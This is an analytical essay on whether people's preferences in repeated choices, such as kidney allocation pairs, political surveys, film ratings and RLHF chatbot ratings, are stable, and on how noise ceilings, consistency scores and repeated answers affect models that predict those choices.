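*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans. The researchers asked them which features of a patient should count, then had them choose one patient from each of three pairs and explain their choices. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues, who had found that people often changed their answers to both.

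Four of the 20 interviewees changed their view of whether a feature mattered while they were reasoning about it. Two changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't count, but at the second pair began to treat them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. These people seem to have been working out what they thought, which somewhat supports the idea that preferences form during a survey. But the interviewers kept asking for reasons, which the surveys don't do, and they spoke to each person only once, so we don't know whether the new views lasted.

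The interviews also suggest that answers may change because people lack information. Four people wanted to know more about the patients before they could decide. A survey respondent who lacks those details has to guess, and may guess differently the next time. For example, they might imagine a patient's dependents as toddlers in one survey and as teenagers in the next.

Other people had rules that a simple model would misrepresent. One person gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects, and another cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Someone could follow such a rule perfectly and still appear to change their weights between sessions, because each session contains different random pairs.

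### Vague minds or vague questions?

Political scientists have argued about unstable survey answers since 1964, when Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, reported on interviews with the same American voters over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

Converse noticed that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did, which suggested that most people weren't gradually changing their minds. He concluded that some people had opinions that never changed, and that the rest had no opinion and answered more or less at random, perhaps because they had never thought about the issue. If 6 people in 20 have a real opinion and half of the other 14 repeat their answer by luck, 13 will give the same answer twice. This model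 almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. For other questions, he had to add to the model a small number of people who had truly changed sides.

Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, replied in 1975 that people have stable attitudes but struggle to express them through vague questions and answer categories. Once he allowed for this measurement error, nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data disappeared. Converse had anticipated the objection. He found that people who had brought up a subject themselves gave much steadier answers to the same questions, so the wording couldn't be the whole problem.

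Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both views. They argued that most people have reasons for taking either side of most issues, and answer according to whichever reasons come to mind at the time. One of their examples is a man who had many opinions about whether the government should guarantee incomes, but could not decide because they conflicted. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work.

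Zaller and Feldman drew some of their evidence from an experiment they had described in more detail in an earlier paper, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987). Interviewers asked people what came to mind as they considered three policy questions, and asked again about a month later. Across the two interviews, about two thirds of people mentioned at least one reason on each side.

A person can answer the same question differently on two occasions without changing their mind, because different reasons may come to mind each time. If 70% of their reasons favour patient A and they decide by the first one they think of, they will choose A 70% of the time. If they think of five and go with the majority, they will choose A about 84% of the time.

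| Account | What we would expect from repeated kidney choices | What the kidney studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Converse: some people have no opinion | On each pair, people are either perfectly consistent or no better than a coin | On divisive pairs, about half of the people fall in between |
| Achen: stable attitudes, vague questions | Changes cluster on close calls and don't build up over time | Both are roughly true |
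| Zaller and Feldman: mixed considerations | Changes cluster on pairs where the features conflict, and depend on what comes to mind | The first is true, and nobody has tested the second |

Converse's account fits the data worst, at least in its simple form. More than 99% of answers to Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs favoured the same patient, so hardly anyone can have been answering at random throughout. Some people may still have had no view about a particular pair. Converse proposed his account for an abstract policy question that most people had never considered, and a choice between two patients is much easier to grasp.

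Achen's account fits the pattern, but it's less clear that vague wording is the cause. Most features in the kidney surveys are numbers, and participants read their definitions beforehand. Some participants wanted more information, so the questions are still somewhat vague, but probably less so than a question about the role of government.

The idea of mixed considerations fits the interviews best. In a kidney survey, the main considerations are on the screen, so people don't have to remember them. This may be why their answers are steadier than answers to political questions. The amount of attention people give each feature could still vary. The researchers shuffled the order of the features every time, so they could check whether people tend to favour the patient who is ahead on the first feature listed.

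### Randomness without a reason

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tested these explanations with 59 surveys. In most of them, as in the kidney surveys, people had to choose between two profiles, such as candidates described by a short list of attributes. They saw the same pair again a few questions later. In 53 of the surveys, an average of 23% of people gave a different answer the second time, apparently without realising they had seen the question before.

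That is close to the upper end of the range for hard kidney pairs, where two answers from the same person would differ 14% to 24% of the time, even though these people had only a few minutes between answers. It also matches the earlier study of knee treatments, in which students were no more consistent straight away than after two weeks. If the same is true of kidney choices, nothing that happens between sessions can explain much of the instability. Two of the kidney studies showed each repeated pair twice in a session, so their data could settle this by comparing how often people's answers disagree within a session and between sessions.

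Jenke and King also tried to reduce instability. In four experiments they compared older political questions with versions that survey experts had improved, and found no significant difference in stability. To test the idea of mixed considerations, they put the same question immediately before the repeated one both times, so that people would have the same thoughts in mind. That didn't help either. They conclude that much of the instability comes from "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning that the way people decide is itself partly random.

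Intrinsic randomness is plausible, and the Bradley-Terry model, read literally, assumes it. But a leading question may fix only a few of the thoughts that affect a choice, so the result doesn't rule out mixed considerations as an explanation. Zaller and Feldman complained that "measurement error" was little more than a name for variation that nobody had explained. The same complaint applies to intrinsic randomness until researchers can say when it will be large or small. Jenke and King try to trace it to people's psychological states and ways of deciding. For kidney choices, the best predictor so far of whether people change their answers is the gap between the patients' scores.

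### What choices can't reveal

Suppose a respondent chooses patient A over patient B six times out of ten. They might think the two patients have equal claims, or be torn between them. They might favour A but sometimes misread the screen, or make different assumptions each time about why B used to drink. Any of these explanations could produce the same ten answers. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices, because even several sessions of data don't contain people's reasons.

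The order of a person's answers gives a little evidence about why they changed. Six As followed by four Bs looks like a change of mind, since someone flipping a coin would switch exactly once in ten answers less than 2% of the time. But the order can't show whether the person found a good reason to prefer B or got tired and stopped reading about the other features.

Researchers can ask people why they changed their answers, but the explanations may be unreliable. In Study 1b, some of the people who said they had changed their minds had not changed any ratings. Asking can also affect what people think. The person who decided that working hours mattered after all was explaining a choice to an interviewer at the time, and might never have thought of it while clicking through 60 pairs alone.

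## Do stable preferences make a predictive model more accurate?

A model might predict people's choices better if its inputs include how consistent each person is. Consistent people might also be easier to predict, even without that information. Sheraz and colleagues concluded that stability information sometimes helps a model, but the gains and losses they found average out to about zero. Keswani and colleagues found that consistent people are clearly easier to predict, although part of that result follows from the definition of consistency.

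### Telling a model who is consistent

Sheraz and colleagues presented their work at a 2023 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and posted a paper in January 2024. Sheraz withdrew it six days later, and its entry describes it as work in progress. That August, Sheraz defended a master's thesis with the same title.

The paper uses two datasets from an online survey about kidney patients, with 30 participants in one and 80 in the other. They appear to come from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, since the numbers of people nearly match and the larger dataset has the same five patient features. For each dataset, Sheraz and colleagues built models at three levels:

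- An individual-level model predicts one participant's choices.
- A group-level model pools the choices of all participants.
- A stability-level model extends the group-level model with information about how stable each participant's answers were.

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of the answers and tested them on the other 20%. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here by which patient the participant chose. One of the three was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before.

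Two datasets and three classifiers give six comparisons between a stability-level model and the matching group-level model. The stability-level model was more accurate in four of them, by 0.21, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.04 percentage points, and less accurate in the other two, by 0.10 and 0.66 points. On average, it was 0.03 points less accurate.

Stability information did "sometimes" improve accuracy. But if it made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, four or more of the six would still favour it about a third of the time. Sheraz and colleagues tested only the XGBoost results for significance, and none of those tests compared the stability level with the group level.

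In the other comparison, the individual-level XGBoost model was the least accurate of the three XGBoost models in the larger dataset. This conflicts with their summary, repeated in the abstract of Sheraz's thesis, that individual-level models did best. A likely reason for the low accuracy is that an individual model has at most about 480 answers to learn from, and with so few, a flexible method like XGBoost can easily fit chance patterns rather than preferences.

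### How large is the sampling error?

Boerstler and colleagues don't give the size of their test sets, but they report enough to estimate it. After exclusions, their four-feature study had 1,109 answers to repeated pairs at six per session, which implies about 185 sessions and 11,100 answers in total. The five-feature study had 5,544 such answers at twelve per session, which implies about 27,700 in total. A test set of one fifth would contain roughly 2,200 answers in the four-feature study and 5,500 in the five-feature study.

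In test sets of that size, a gain of 0.21 points means getting about 5 or 12 more answers right.

Two models tested on the same answers will make many of the same mistakes, so the uncertainty depends on how often only one of them is right. If this happens on a share $d$ of $n$ test answers, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If the models differ on 5% of the answers ($d$ = 5%), the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points for the smaller dataset and 0.6 for the larger. Even if $d$ is only 1%, the margins are 0.4 and 0.3 points, both larger than any of the four gains. The loss of 0.66 points is harder to dismiss, because it could fall outside the margin if it came from the larger dataset. But one such result among six comparisons would not be strong evidence that stability information reduces accuracy.

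These estimates assume that Sheraz and colleagues excluded about the same answers as Boerstler and colleagues. If they kept everyone, and everyone answered all 600 questions, the margins with $d$ at 5% would shrink to about 0.7 and 0.4 points, still larger than the gains. The formula also treats every answer as independent, but answers from the same person tend to resemble one another, so the real uncertainty about how the models would do with new people is larger.

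### Why a stability score might not help

A stability score describes how often someone gives their usual answer, but not what that answer is, which limits how much the score can improve a predictive model's accuracy.

Suppose two people both prefer patient A, but one chooses A 95% of the time and the other 60%. The best prediction for both people is A, so a model that includes the stability of their preferences will make the same predictions as one that doesn't. Either model will be right 77.5% of the time on average.

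The score would help if the model had to predict the probability of each choice. A model without it might give both people a 77.5% chance of choosing A, when it could use the score to give one 95% and the other 60%. This would improve the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, from 0.174 to 0.144 (lower is better). A hospital could use such probabilities to decide when to ask the person again instead of relying on the model.

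Accuracy could still improve if consistent people valued different things from less consistent people. For instance, if they cared more about years of life gained, a high consistency score would be a reason to predict that they would choose the patient with more to gain. A model might also learn to rely more on consistent people's training answers. Both effects could be small, and the group-level model may already have had some of this information. The features listed in Sheraz and colleagues include time taken and what seems to be a count of how often the participant changed their mind, which are both signs of hesitation. A model that has to predict a choice before the participant makes it can't use either.

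### What else could the score reveal?

If the stability-level model had done better, there would be other explanations to rule out. The following are possible, but nobody has shown that they affected the results.

The stability score could improve accuracy by identifying participants. If every participant has a slightly different score, a decision tree can use it to pick out a single person and learn that person's preferences, even if it learns nothing about stability. The location features could also identify people. Sheraz and colleagues list nine cities for the smaller dataset and 29 for the larger, along with participants' state, age group, religion and marital status. In a dataset of 30 people, a location of Coventry and an age group may be enough to identify someone. The group-level model could then already tell many participants apart, so the score would add little.

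The stability score may also contain information about the test answers. Suppose someone sees a pair ten times, eight of those answers go into the training set, and all eight are for patient A. If the researchers calculated stability from all ten answers, a score of 100% for that pair means that both test answers are also A, while a score of 80% means that both are B. An average over several pairs would still give away some information, but less. The researchers could avoid this by calculating the score from training answers only.

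A random split will usually put copies of a repeated pair in both the training and test sets. Repeated pairs made up 10% of each session in one study by Boerstler and colleagues and 20% in the other. A model that had memorised a person's earlier answers to these pairs would score well on them without having learned how the person weighs up new patients. Some test questions may also have had obvious answers, because the larger dataset includes patients with −1 years of life gained, a value that Boerstler and colleagues used only in attention checks.

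Repeated pairs and cues that give away the answer would raise the accuracy of all the models, whereas an input that identifies the participant or leaked test answers would favour the stability-level model. Since that model showed no average gain, there is no inflated benefit to explain. However, the design could provide little evidence for or against a benefit.

For a cleaner test, researchers could calculate each person's stability from early sessions and use it to predict their choices in later ones, leaving out the repeated pairs. They could then replace each person's score with a random number that stays the same across sessions. If the random numbers improved accuracy as much as the real scores, the model would only be using the scores to identify people.

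### Are consistent people easier to predict?

Keswani and colleagues compared prediction errors across their four groups, formed by splitting people at the median on response stability and on model stability. For each participant, they trained two neural networks on 80% of the person's answers and tested them on the rest. One network, a flexible version of the Bradley-Terry model, scores each patient and predicts that the participant will choose the one with the higher score. The other takes both patients as input and predicts the choice directly.

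The score-based network's error rate was 0.16 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both, which means 16 more wrong predictions per 100 choices. The direct network showed a similar pattern. People who were stable on only one measure were in between, with error rates about 0.11 lower than people who were unstable on both.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The gap between the most and least stable groups was only 0.05, and the error rate was higher for every group than with the individual networks. GPT-2's input described the differences between the two patients but apparently not who was answering, so the model could only learn what people in general would choose. Stability therefore helps most when the model is fitted to one person, because such a model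 can easily predict choices based on unusual but settled values that a pooled model would often get wrong.

### How much of the gap is built in?

Some of this gap would exist even if the models understood everyone equally well. Let $s$ be a person's stability, and let $q$ be the share of questions on which a model predicts the person's usual answer. If $s$ is the same for every question and departures from the usual answer are random, then

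$$\text{accuracy} = qs + (1-q)(1-s)$$

The model is right when it predicts a person's usual answer and the person gives it, or when it predicts the unusual answer and the person gives that. Suppose the model predicts the usual answer 90% of the time ($q$ = 90%) for two people, one 95% stable and the other 80% stable. It will be 86% accurate for the first person and 74% accurate for the second, a gap of 12 points, although it has learned both people's usual answers equally well.

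Training on random answers also makes the model's predictions worse. If this lowered $q$ to 85% for the less steady person, accuracy would fall to 71% and the gap would grow to 15 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that random answers alone could produce a gap about as large as the one Keswani and colleagues found.

The way the researchers grouped people also builds in some of the link between stability and accuracy. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions will usually agree only if each has captured a pattern that holds across sessions, which is close to what makes a person predictable. So when the researchers sorted people by how well their models agreed, they were partly sorting them by how easy they were to model. They also based the sorting on answers from all the sessions, including answers they then used to test the predictions.

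People with stable answers also used fewer features. With 60 answers to learn from, a model can more easily predict someone who decides only by years of life gained than someone who weighs all eight features, even if the second person never contradicts themselves. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from simplicity rather than stability. It is hard to say how much, since random answers can also make a person seem to use more features than they do.

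Researchers could separate these explanations by simulating a perfectly consistent twin of each participant, using the weights from that person's fitted model, and training new models on the twin's choices. If the twins of the least stable people were also hard to predict, complexity would be part of the reason. Adding random errors to each twin's answers, at the rate seen in the real person's repeated pairs, would then show how much of the remaining gap random answers could explain.

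### Does accuracy fade over time?

If people's values change, a model trained on one session should get worse at predicting their answers in later ones. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each session and tested it on the sessions that followed, in batches of ten questions. When the score-based network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, its errors for the least stable group increased significantly with the number of questions since training. The increase fell just short of significance for the network trained on the second session (p = 0.06).

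They also fitted a regression to the error rates, and its coefficients show how large the changes were. The table gives the error rates the regression implies for models trained on the first session, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of separate sessions | Error 10 questions after training | Error 240 questions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
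| Stable | Stable | 15% | 17% |
| Stable | Unstable | 23% | 23% |
| Unstable | Stable | 17% | 22% |
| Unstable | Unstable | 27% | 31% |

After ten questions, the error rate for the least stable group was already about 12 points higher than for the most stable group. It rose by about 4 points over the remaining four sessions. A change in these people's values during the study therefore can't be the main reason they were hard to predict.

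The increase is also not clearly specific to the least stable group. In the table, the error rate rose slightly more for people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable than for the least stable group. When Keswani and colleagues trained on the second session, the error rate grew faster for the most stable group than for the least stable group with both kinds of network. The estimates at different points also come from different sets of people, because only those who completed all five sessions could be tested 240 questions later.

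The table also suggests that model stability matters more than response stability. People with unstable answers but stable models were easier to predict than people with stable answers but unstable models, though the difference wasn't significant in the main comparison, which used 80% of each person's answers for training. We would expect model stability to matter more if grouping people by it also partly grouped them by how predictable they are.

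A real increase in prediction errors could come from participants getting tired and answering more carelessly in later sessions, even if their values hadn't changed.

### The noise ceiling

In the formula above, a model that always predicts a person's usual answer has a $q$ of 100%, so its accuracy equals $s$. No model that relies on the person's values and the question can do better. This limit, which depends on how often people contradict their own earlier answers, is called the noise ceiling.

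On the three divisive pairs in the five-feature study by Boerstler and colleagues, people gave their usual answer 86.7% of the time on average. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would therefore be wrong about 13% of the time. A model that got 80% of these choices right could improve by only about 7 percentage points, a third of the 20-point gap between its accuracy and a perfect score.

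The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on the information it is given. If that information doesn't identify who is answering, the model can do no better than predict the group's most common choice every time.

| Pair of patients | Ceiling for a model that doesn't know who is answering | Ceiling for a model that knows each person's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Divisive pair 1 | 63% | 86% |
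| Divisive pair 2 | 53% | 86% |
| Divisive pair 3 | 72% | 88% |
| The three easy pairs | 99% or more | 99% or more |

On the second pair, a pooled model can hardly do better than chance, even though most participants have a fairly settled preference. This probably largely explains why GPT-2 did worse than the individual networks. It also means that a pooled model's errors are poor evidence that people's preferences are unstable.

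The ceiling on a model's accuracy is hard to estimate when people answer each question only a few times. The share of answers that match a person's usual answer overstates the ceiling, because chance inflates that share. Agreement between two sessions tends to understate it, because a person's past answer can also be a slip, which makes it a worse guide than their usual answer.

Brain researchers face the same problem when they test how well a model predicts brain activity. *AVID* (2026), a paper on a dataset of brain scans, estimates ceilings from two responses to each stimulus but treats them as coarse checks on repeatability rather than precise upper limits. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) reports that common estimators underestimate the ceiling on average. It adds that the true ceiling would be lower for a model meant to capture only what different brains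 have in common. Similarly, a pooled model of kidney choices has a lower ceiling than a model of one person's choices.

The groups in Keswani and colleagues' study could be compared more fairly by measuring the model's accuracy for each person against that person's ceiling. Suppose a model is 85% accurate for a person whose ceiling is 97%, and 72% accurate for a person whose ceiling is 84%. The raw gap is 13 points, but both models fall 12 points short of the ceiling. If the real gaps looked like this, unstable people would be harder to predict only because their answers were noisier. If a gap remained after this adjustment, something else would be making them hard to model.

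### Scoring simulated people against the real ones

Researchers have also used people's own consistency as a benchmark outside kidney allocation. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can answer questions as a particular person would. In June and July 2024, 1,052 American adults talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. They also answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played games for real money. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

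The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, which receives information about a person, with the answer to the target question removed, and an instruction to imitate that person. The table shows how often different methods matched participants' first answers to 150 survey questions.

| Method | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
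| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation that hadn't trained on the target questions falls 27 points short of a perfect score. The participants themselves would have fallen about 20 points short, so Park and colleagues also report accuracy divided by participants' consistency. This ratio is 0.92 for the simulation and 0.86 for an earlier version built with GPT-4o from the same kinds of information. The participants' answers were the same for both versions, so the improvement must come from the model and how the researchers used it.

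Always giving the most common answer would match people 59.3% of the time, which is already about 0.75 of their own consistency. The simulation's 0.92 covers about two thirds of the distance from that baseline to participants' own consistency. A model that knew each person's usual answer could score above 1.0, since it could predict their answers better than their previous answer does.

If 79.5% of answers match, the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a model could reach, lies between 79.5% and about 89%. This assumes that a participant's two answers to a question are independent and that their underlying tendencies haven't changed. The ceiling is at the bottom of the range if some answers are fixed and the rest are split evenly among the options people are considering. It approaches the top if nearly every question has a clear favourite answer and a similar small chance of a slip.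 If people remembered and repeated some of their first answers, the agreement would be inflated and the true ceiling could be lower.

For questions answered on an ordered scale or with yes or no, Park and colleagues also correct correlations for noise, using a formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_{\text{person}}\,R_{\text{simulation}}}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the simulated and real answers, and each $R$ is the correlation between two rounds of answers from the same source. On the ordered scales, $r$ was 0.64. Participants' two rounds correlated at 0.76 and the simulation's at about 0.98, so the corrected correlation is 0.74. A simulation that tracked people's underlying views perfectly would score 1. The participants' own 0.76 is not the right benchmark, because it hasn't been corrected for noise. On this measure the simulation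 is much further from the best possible result than 0.92 suggests.

Predictions can fail for reasons other than unstable answers. In the money games, which include deciding how much to share with a stranger, participants' choices correlated at 0.44 on average with their own choices two weeks later. The interview-based simulations correlated with participants' choices at only 0.11, or 0.19 after correction for noise. People's willingness to share therefore had a stable part that the model didn't pick up from the interviews.

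A model's own stability also does not show how accurate it is. When Park and colleagues ran the best simulation twice for 200 participants, it gave the same survey answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the participants.

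## How should a model use repeated answers?

Sheraz and colleagues gave a model information about how consistent each person was, but this made no clear difference to its accuracy. Researchers can use repeated answers more directly by combining several answers into one, leaving out people or answers that seem unreliable, or training the model to predict how often a person would choose each patient.

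### Taking the majority

The simplest option is to ask the same question three or five times and train the model on the more common answer. Suppose a person gives their dominant answer with probability $s$ each time, independently of earlier answers. The majority of three answers then matches the dominant one with probability

$$s^3 + 3s^2(1-s)$$

| Chance that a single answer is the dominant one | Majority of three | Majority of five |
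|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 65% | 72% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 95% | 99% | Over 99% |

Repeating a question works well when a person has a fairly clear preference and sometimes departs from it, but it does little when the person is almost evenly split. If someone chooses one option 55% of the time, a researcher would need about 160 answers for the majority to be right nine times in ten, and would then know only that the person leans very slightly one way.

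Repeating questions also leaves room for fewer different pairs. A 60-question session can cover 60 pairs once or 20 pairs three times. If someone gives their dominant answer 80% of the time on every pair, the first design yields 60 training answers, about 48 of which match the dominant answer, and the second yields 20 majority answers, about 18 of which match. The 60 different pairs are usually better for estimating a person's weights, even though the majority answers are less noisy. In a Bradley-Terry model with fixed weights, an answer to a random new pair is on average as informative as another answer to an old one, and more varied pairs spread the information more evenly across the features. Taking a majority also discards information, because it treats three As out of three the same as two out of three.

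Repeating a question makes more sense when the answer to that particular question matters, such as when it will be used to test a model. But using the majority answer also raises the noise ceiling. For people who are 80% stable, the ceiling is 80% against single answers and 90% against majorities of three, so scores from the two kinds of test aren't comparable.

### Rating films again

Designers of recommender systems, which predict what a user will like, faced this choice long before the kidney studies. At the ACM RecSys conference in 2009, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues presented *Rate it again*, which tested whether asking people to rate films a second time would improve recommendations. They reported large gains in accuracy from cleaning up the ratings this way, and concluded that having users re-rate an old item can sometimes help more than having them rate a new one.

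*Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems*, a 2011 patent application by Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, describes a method for handling repeated ratings. If a user's two ratings of an item differ slightly, the program keeps the one nearer the middle of the scale, because a mild rating affects recommendations less and so does less harm if it is wrong. If the ratings differ by more than a set threshold, the program deletes both. With a threshold of one star, it would keep the 4 from a 5 and a 4, but delete both a 5 and a 2.

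It isn't practical to ask everyone to rate everything twice, so Amatriain and colleagues looked for the ratings most worth repeating. Repeating extreme ratings improved accuracy more than repeating middling ones, even though people are typically less consistent about films they rate in the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings affect recommendations more, and the usual accuracy measure squares each error, so large errors count heavily. Amatriain and colleagues also suggest having all users re-rate a few items, then asking only the inconsistent users to re-rate more.

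This method doesn't carry over well to choices between two patients, because there is no milder answer to keep. Deleting every pair on which a person's two answers conflict would make people look more decisive than they are. Someone with a 67% chance of choosing patient A will choose A twice about 45% of the time and B twice about 11% of the time, so A is the choice in about 80% of the pairs that remain. In a Bradley-Terry model, this deletion doubles the apparent gap between any two patients, and therefore every weight. The model would still predict the same choices, but with too much confidence.

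Later work on recommender systems has questioned whether a user has one correct rating for each item. Jasberg and Sizov (2017) also found that users rate the same items differently when asked repeatedly, and proposed treating a rating as a probability distribution, which makes a system's accuracy uncertain too. Suppose a person gives their dominant answer 80% of the time on each of 100 pairs, and a model always predicts that answer. The model's expected score is 80, but its score will vary by about 4 points from one round of answers to the next. Another model that scores 3 points higher on a single round may therefore be no better.

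### Removing inconsistent people

Another option is to leave out people whose answers seem unreliable. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model further using people's ratings or comparisons of its responses. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether these judgements express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They divide answers into four types. Each example in the table shows one person's scores for the same chatbot response on different occasions.

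| Type of answer | Example | Suggested treatment | Share of 44 inconsistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A routine greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 57% |
| Constructed preference: the person assembles one on the spot | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 32% |
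| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | A reply that merely repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters | 9% |
| Genuine preference, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training | 2% |

The cases come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues selected those where someone had scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The percentages therefore describe only inconsistent ratings, and don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also used the content of the response to classify these ratings. They counted inconsistent ratings as non-attitudes if the response offered no real basis for a preference, and as constructed preferences if people could reasonably judge the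 response in more than one way. Given these definitions, it is not surprising that they classified all the inconsistent ratings of generic content as non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at what would happen if developers removed inconsistent raters. They used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 chatbot prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points.

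These figures don't measure how often people changed their answers, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Instead, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or harm to children. For person $a$ and theme $t$,

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

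A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within the theme varied as much as a random selection of their ratings. But someone may have good reason to rate two prompts on the same theme very differently. For example, a rater might rate a question about recognising the signs of self-harm as harmless and a request for methods as very harmful. This rater is paying attention to the difference between the prompts, yet gets a higher inconsistency score than someone who rates both as very harmful.

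The published figure of 18.6% probably adds two separate results. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts when they used only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Together these make 28 changes, or 18.7%. If the published figure is this sum, it overstates the effect of removing the less consistent half, which changed only 17 verdicts, about 11%.

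Similarly, the 13 points are the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points. Small panels often disagree about borderline prompts, so some verdicts might have changed whichever raters were removed. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, aiming to take about 64% of the total from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many reversals to expect by chance.

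The more consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful, so removing the less consistent ones would make the group's verdicts stricter as well as less noisy. Demographic and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, improves the resulting model.

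### Keeping only strong preferences

A researcher can also filter individual answers by how strongly people feel about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past questions. Only one response in each pair used stored information about the person. They rated one response much better or slightly better, or rated the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same responses again.

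| First answer | Preferred the same response three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

We would expect this pattern if close calls are less stable, but the evidence is weak. The 75 comparisons came from only ten people, and even if all the comparisons were independent, a 15-point difference would not be statistically significant. The percentages are also not directly comparable with those for kidney choices, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time.

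Because of this retest, the researchers built and tested their model using only the strong preferences. That left 291 of the 673 judgements in which a participant had preferred one response. Their model predicted 72.8% of these correctly, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the responses without training on participants' choices. The comparison is fair because both models were tested on the same pairs. But the 72.8% is weak evidence of how well the model would predict slight preferences, which made up more than half of the original choices.

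Asking how strong a preference is is easier than retesting it, because it takes an extra click instead of another session. If a larger study found that strength reliably predicts stability, researchers could ask about strength every time and retest only a sample.

### Predicting how often someone would choose each patient

A model can also learn from conflicting answers without any cleaning. If someone chooses patient A in $k$ of $n$ presentations, logistic regression looks for weights that make the following quantity, summed over all pairs, as large as possible:

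$$k \ln p + (n-k)\ln(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the model's predicted chance that the person chooses A. For a single pair, the best value of $p$ is $k/n$. Two A answers out of three therefore pull the prediction towards 67%, whereas using only the majority answer would pull it towards 100%.

Repeated answers can distinguish an inconsistent person from an unsuitable model, which can look the same when there is only one answer per pair. Suppose a model predicts a 57% chance that a person will choose option A, and they choose it ten times out of ten. That would happen less than 1% of the time if the 57% were right. The person probably has a firm preference that the model doesn't capture, perhaps because they care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. If they choose A six times out of ten, the model is probably about right, and a more complicated one wouldn't do much better.

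Researchers can also let people say that they can't decide, so that indifference no longer looks like inconsistency. McElfresh and colleagues proposed models of this kind in *Indecision Modeling* (2021). In a simple version, the person compares the patients' scores, with some random error, and chooses only if the difference exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 and the same kind of error as in the Bradley-Terry model, someone who scores two patients equally chooses A 27% of the time, B 27% and neither 46%. If A scores 3 higher than B, they choose A 88% of the time and remain undecided about 10% of the time.

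Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option for chatbot ratings and suggest tracking how often people use it. But some people may choose it to avoid thinking. The option also does not distinguish people who find two claims equal from people who are torn between them or want more information, so a survey may need to offer these as separate answers.

### Recent answers and mistaken answers

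If people's values are changing, a model can give older answers less weight, for instance by halving each answer's weight with every session. If their answers vary at random, recent answers are no better than old ones. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend reweighting for legitimate changes of view and noise-robust training for random variation. They cite Son and colleagues for a method that favours recent choices, and Chowdhury and colleagues for one that tolerates mistaken choices.

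Recency weights waste data when participants' preferences haven't changed. If five sessions have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the 300 answers are only about as informative as 170 equally weighted ones. In the kidney studies, most of the disagreement between sessions didn't seem to build up over time, so recency weights would probably have done more harm than good for most participants.

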